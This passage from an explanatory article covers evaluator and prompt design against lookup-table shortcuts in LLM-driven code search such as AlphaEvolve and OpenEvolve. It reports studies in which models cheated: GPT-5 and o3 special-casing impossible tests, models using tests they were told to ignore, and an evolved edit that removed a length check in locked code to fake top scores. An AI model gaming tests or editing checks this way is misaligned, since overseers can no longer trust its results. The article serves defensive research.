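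Without the third line, the ban would also forbid legitimate tables, such as a calendar program's list of month lengths. The second line is still a little too strict, because a recursive program often needs a separate branch for its smallest input. The user could exempt such base cases, but a program could then contain any stored answer labeled as a base case. OpenEvolve's documentation warns against prompts that are too vague or so restrictive that they prevent useful changes. It recommends running a draft prompt for 20 to 50 rounds, noting the model's poor choices, and adding guidance about them.

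A rule in the prompt also has to match what the evaluator rewards. In the tiling experiment, the prompt asked for all *n*, but the evaluator scored only perfect squares. Readers can look for other mismatches in Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025), which shows the prompt and checking code side by side for many of Georgiev and colleagues' 67 problems.

### Do models obey?

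In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) tested a ban on using test cases. They gave five small and mid-sized models 148 hard Python tasks. The prompt contained no tests, all the tests, or about half of them. When it contained tests, they tried it with and without the sentence "You must NOT use them to write your code". Each model wrote five solutions per task for each prompt. A solution counted as a pass only if it passed every test for the task, including any left out of the prompt.

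| Model | No tests | All tests | All tests, with ban | Half the tests | Half the tests, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 31.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 15.5% | 37.2% | 37.8% | 29.1% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 49.2% | 52.4% | 39.5% | 37.8% |

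The ban barely changed the pass rates. When the prompt included all the tests, four of the five models did slightly better with the ban than without it, though differences this small could be chance.

The ban changed how Ministral's code looked but not its pass rate. When Ministral could see all the tests, its programs differed by about 41 lines on average from the ones it wrote without tests. Adding the ban reduced the difference to 18 lines, so someone comparing the code might have thought the model was complying. The ban hardly changed GPT-5 nano's code.

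Few of these programs seem to have been lookup tables. The researchers read the code for more than 30 tasks and found that the models mostly used the tests to fill in details. One task asked for data from "a given URL or local file". The models wrote code for ordinary file paths when they didn't have the tests, and for the `file://` addresses used in the tests when they did. In the extreme case, models copied from the tests into the program, which could backfire. OpenCoder copied an empty dictionary from one test, and its program then failed to raise an error that the task required.

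Seeing half the tests raised pass rates by 12 to 19 percentage points, which also suggests that the models were not using lookup tables, since a table of the visible answers would normally have failed the hidden tests. The study is therefore good evidence that these models use information they have been told to ignore, but weak evidence about a ban on lookup tables. The instruction to ignore the tests was also odd, because some tests required details that the task description left out, such as the exact text of an error message.

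Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating more directly. They altered the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the task, so a correct program would fail and any program that passed had almost certainly cheated. On 103 contest problems, they compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests:

- The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests.
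- The second left out the request to pass the tests.
- The third asked the model to point out faulty tests and added that "A correct implementation is more important than passing flawed tests".
- The strictest told the model to stop if it found a faulty test, and added "Do NOT try to carve out the code to pass the tests".

GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each cheated on more than 85% of the problems under both of the looser prompts, with GPT-5 reaching 92%, so leaving out "pass all tests" did little by itself to reduce cheating. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of the problems and o3 on 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original problems.

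Strict wording worked much less well on 349 repair tasks from real software projects. Replacing a looser prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting the models end a task by reporting an error in it helped more. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. Allowing several attempts with feedback, as a code search does, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

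Zhong and colleagues also tried limiting access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero but lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and stopped the models from editing them, but the models could still write special cases for the tests.

Those models are well out of date, and some newer ones follow such a ban reliably. In Vaid's 2026 experiments, which also banned special cases for test inputs, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. But gpt-5.6-luna cheated far more often, despite the ban, when it was also told, in one more sentence of the same prompt, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

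A ban on lookup tables might also give the model the idea of using one. Zhong and colleagues found the least cheating with their strictest prompt, even though it referred openly to forcing code through the tests. This is some reassurance, but their models could already see that no honest program would pass. No published experiment seems to have tested the effect directly by running the same code search with and without a ban. The ban should also not contain information that makes cheating easier. For example, "Do not write special cases for 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36" reveals exactly which inputs the evaluator uses.

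In a search with hundreds of candidates, the evaluator has to enforce the rule even if the instruction works 99% of the time, as the strictest prompt did for GPT-5. A single violation can spread if it scores well.

### Google's rules for AlphaEvolve

Much of Google Cloud's advice is about limiting what the model can see or change. The scoring code goes in a separate file that the model can't see. By default, the prompt also leaves out the fixed code around the evolve block, though a setting described in Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* adds it. Anyone who turns that setting on should check that this code contains no test answers.

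Google Cloud also advises users to keep raw data in the evaluator and out of the prompt so that it doesn't waste space or dilute the model's attention. Doing so removes the easiest source of answers to copy, but the evaluator's feedback can reintroduce those answers. Google Cloud recommends specific, concise feedback, which AlphaEvolve adds to later prompts. "Wrong for *n* = 25, expected 32" fits that advice but gives the model an entry for a lookup table. "Uses too many tiles on large grids" would be safer.

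To protect the fixed code, the user compares it with the original and rejects any candidate that has changed it. The same advice includes the forbidden-function, running-time and fixed-seed checks. Google Cloud also warns that if the score is a weighted sum of several measures, the search may raise one and neglect the rest. It suggests lowering that measure's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

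A penalty must be large enough to cancel what a program gains by breaking a constraint. For a score of the form "performance minus *w* times the violation", Google Cloud recommends a much larger *w* if programs still gain from violations. In Oved and colleagues' scheduling task, the exploit scored 21,277 by leaving out 297 of 300 transactions, while the best honest programs scored about 4,400. A penalty of 50 per missing transaction would reduce the exploit's score only to 6,427. The penalty would have to be about 57 to bring that score below those of the honest programs.

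Rejecting the program outright avoids this calculation. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving a program that fails validation a score of −10,000 or −100,000, and AlphaEvolve then ignores that program. This number should replace the program's score, because subtracting 10,000 from the scheduling exploit's score would leave it with 11,277, which would still be the winning score.

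The same page recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four tests out of five, and soft penalties even for hard constraints, so that the search can identify programs that are nearly right. This helps general programs improve, but it also rewards each entry added to a lookup table. The user can follow both pieces of advice by treating weak results and broken rules differently. A general program that uses a few tiles too many should get partial credit, but a program that stores tilings for particular grid sizes should get none in generalizer mode, however many cases it passes.

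These rules are sensible, but Google Cloud gives no figures for how well any of them works.

### A missing length check

The cache-eviction experiments in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* show how much harm one missing check can do. A language model stores data about every token it reads, and the evolved policies had to choose which tokens to keep when the model could keep only about 12% of them. The best policies from two runs scored 95.6 on a reading benchmark, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with nothing discarded.

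In fact, both policies kept everything. The code that chose the tokens originally ended with this line:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

The first part moves the *k* highest-scoring tokens to the end of the list, and `[-k:]` keeps only those. The model's edit had dropped `[-k:]`, so the function returned the whole list, and the evaluator never counted the tokens. After the researchers restored `[-k:]`, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 70.6 scored by an existing hand-designed method.

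The evaluator now checks that each policy returns the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates and no positions outside the text. It treats a violation as invalid output, so the program gets no credit for accuracy. Requiring the exact number would reject some legitimate programs. The study's best policy, for example, keeps tokens in blocks of 20, so for a text of 4,096 tokens and a limit of 491, it keeps 24 blocks, or at most 480 tokens. For policies of this kind, the evaluator accepts a count rounded to whole blocks.

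In a longer run, the researchers put the selection step outside the evolve block, so programs could change only how they scored the tokens. By iteration 1073, the best policy scored 90.7 in the search's own evaluation, close to the 91.2 of the study's best policy. At iteration 1264, an edit to the locked code removed `[-k:]` again. The resulting program scored 95.6 and became the new best, and the search did not keep the earlier one. The researchers had to go back and report the program from iteration 1073. They could not repeat the run in time because it had a budget of seven days on one GPU and two similar runs had stalled.

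The edit got through because OpenEvolve's software applied changes anywhere in the file. The paper also reports that OpenEvolve's default prompt asked for improvements to the program without mentioning the evolve block, but elsewhere it describes the prompt as asking for changes to that block, so it is not entirely clear what the model had read. Even with a clear instruction, the software could still have applied a forbidden edit.

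The researchers propose adding about ten lines of code that reject edits outside the block, and a sentence in the prompt that states this rule. They had drafted the code but not yet added the sentence. They also suggest using a stronger reasoning model, which they think would be more likely to respect a boundary that the software doesn't enforce, though they did not test this. The length check would have caught the exploit in all three runs, because each program returned every token.

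None of these programs stored answers. The study supports enforcing rules in code, but it doesn't show how well any particular rule works against lookup tables.

### Making a table unprofitable

Some design choices reduce how much a lookup table can raise a program's score, so the user doesn't have to recognise one. The simplest is to score each program on many related problems. Georgiev and colleagues report significantly better results when a single AlphaEvolve experiment covered a family of problems, such as arranging different numbers of points in different dimensions. Their explanation is that a method that works well for one combination is a good starting point for others. A large family also makes each stored answer worth less. With five equally weighted cases, one correct entry adds 20% of the full score, but with 500 it adds 0.2%.

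The prompt can also show the model solutions for far fewer cases than the evaluator scores. Georgiev and colleagues found that showing earlier solutions only for small *n* improved generalisation, and they call this a "less is more" approach. In the tiling experiment, the prompt included tilings of several small grids, while the evaluator tested small and large ones. If a prompt shows solutions for 4 of 20 scored sizes, a program that only copies them can get at most 20% of the cases right.

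They give tiling, block stacking and Kakeya sets as examples of this approach, but no side-by-side comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. Showing fewer solutions also can't correct a poor choice of scored cases, such as the tiling search's perfect squares.

Georgiev and colleagues make a similar point about restricting a program's inputs or features. For the travelling salesman problem, the evaluator could shuffle the cities and pass the program only the distances between them, without the map's name or coordinates. This removes the most convenient keys for a lookup table, but may also remove information that a good heuristic would use.

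Penalizing code size discourages tables more directly, because a table grows with the number of cases it covers. Google Cloud suggests making code length or complexity a secondary target, mainly for readability, and reports that AlphaEvolve can shrink files by up to 50% without losing performance. But if the penalty counts characters, the model can reduce it by deleting comments, so Google Cloud recommends counting the nodes in the syntax tree or using cyclomatic complexity, which measures the number of separate paths through the code.

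A size penalty can deter lookup tables only if there are many cases. In the tiling problem, each dictionary entry adds two nodes. Suppose the score is the share of cases a program gets right, minus λ for each node. With 500 cases, an entry adds 0.002 to the score and its nodes subtract 2λ, so new entries lower the score if λ is above 0.001. The correct formula has 11 nodes, so it loses only 0.022 at λ = 0.002. With five cases, an entry adds 0.2, so λ would have to exceed 0.1. The formula would then lose more than 1.1 and score below a program that always returns 0.

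The recommended measures also have gaps. Cyclomatic complexity does not rise with the length of a dictionary, because a dictionary contains no branches. Counting nodes catches the dictionary but misses a table packed into one long number, so a search with a node penalty would favour packing the answers this way. The penalty should therefore also count the digits in constants.

### Keeping flagged programs out of later prompts

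A program that a check or a judge has flagged may stay in the search even if it gets a low score. In OpenEvolve's sample settings, each prompt includes three top programs and two chosen for diversity, and an unusual program with a poor score might be one of those two. The model could then learn the shortcut from it. In Vaid's experiments, about a third of the agents that saw a cheat marked as rejected still cheated. Keeping flagged programs out of the prompts altogether is safer. Vesper already bars programs flagged by its judge from becoming parents.

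OpenEvolve lets the user supply a function called `admit`, which decides whether a new candidate may enter the population:

```python
strategy = PopulationStrategy(
    admit=lambda state, candidate, island: not is_flagged(candidate)
)
```

Here `is_flagged` stands for the user's own check. OpenEvolve always admits the initial program, so the user has to check that one separately.

If the user discovers a shortcut late in the search, removing one program won't be enough, because its descendants may contain the same code. The user can add a check for the shortcut and run it on every program in the database. Descendants without the shortcut can stay, but the user should remove any program that still has it, even one with useful ideas, because the model could copy the shortcut again.

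A check that bars programs does the most harm when it repeatedly makes the same mistake. Rejecting a random 5% of legitimate programs slows the search slightly, but rejecting every program that contains a list of month lengths prevents the search from using that approach. The user can look for such mistakes by reading a sample of the rejected programs. Google Cloud recommends recording why each program failed validation, and AlphaEvolve doesn't use these records to guide the search.

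### A proof for every input

If a proof shows that a program is right for every allowed input, it no longer matters how the program was made or which cases it has seen. Georgiev and colleagues' work on Kakeya sets is the best example. For every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one of AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional constructions has this many points:

¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

This gives 53 of the 125 points in the space for *p* = 5, and 697 of 2,197 for *p* = 13. A proof can cover infinitely many primes, while a table can list sets for only finitely many. A proof also makes the claim's limits clear, since the formula does not cover *p* = 7 or *p* = 11.

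AlphaProof could produce a computer-checked proof only if the proof software's library already contained every step the argument needed. Many heuristics have no comparable theorem to prove. For example, nobody can prove that a scheduling rule will perform well on all future traffic. The user may still be able to prove a narrower property, such as that a travelling-salesman program always visits every city once, but must test the program on new cases to judge how short its routes are.

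A proof of a formula also does not guarantee that code computes it correctly. The tiling formula holds for every *n*, but the program `ceil(n + 2*sqrt(n) - 3)` gives wrong answers for some large *n*. At *n* = 300,000² + 1, the exact value before rounding up is 90,000,599,998.0000033, so the answer is 90,000,599,999. Ordinary floating-point numbers of this size are about 0.000015 apart, so the program loses the fraction and returns 90,000,599,998. Tests on grids a few thousand squares wide would not catch this error. The version `n - 2 + isqrt(4*n - 1)` uses only whole numbers and is correct for every *n*.
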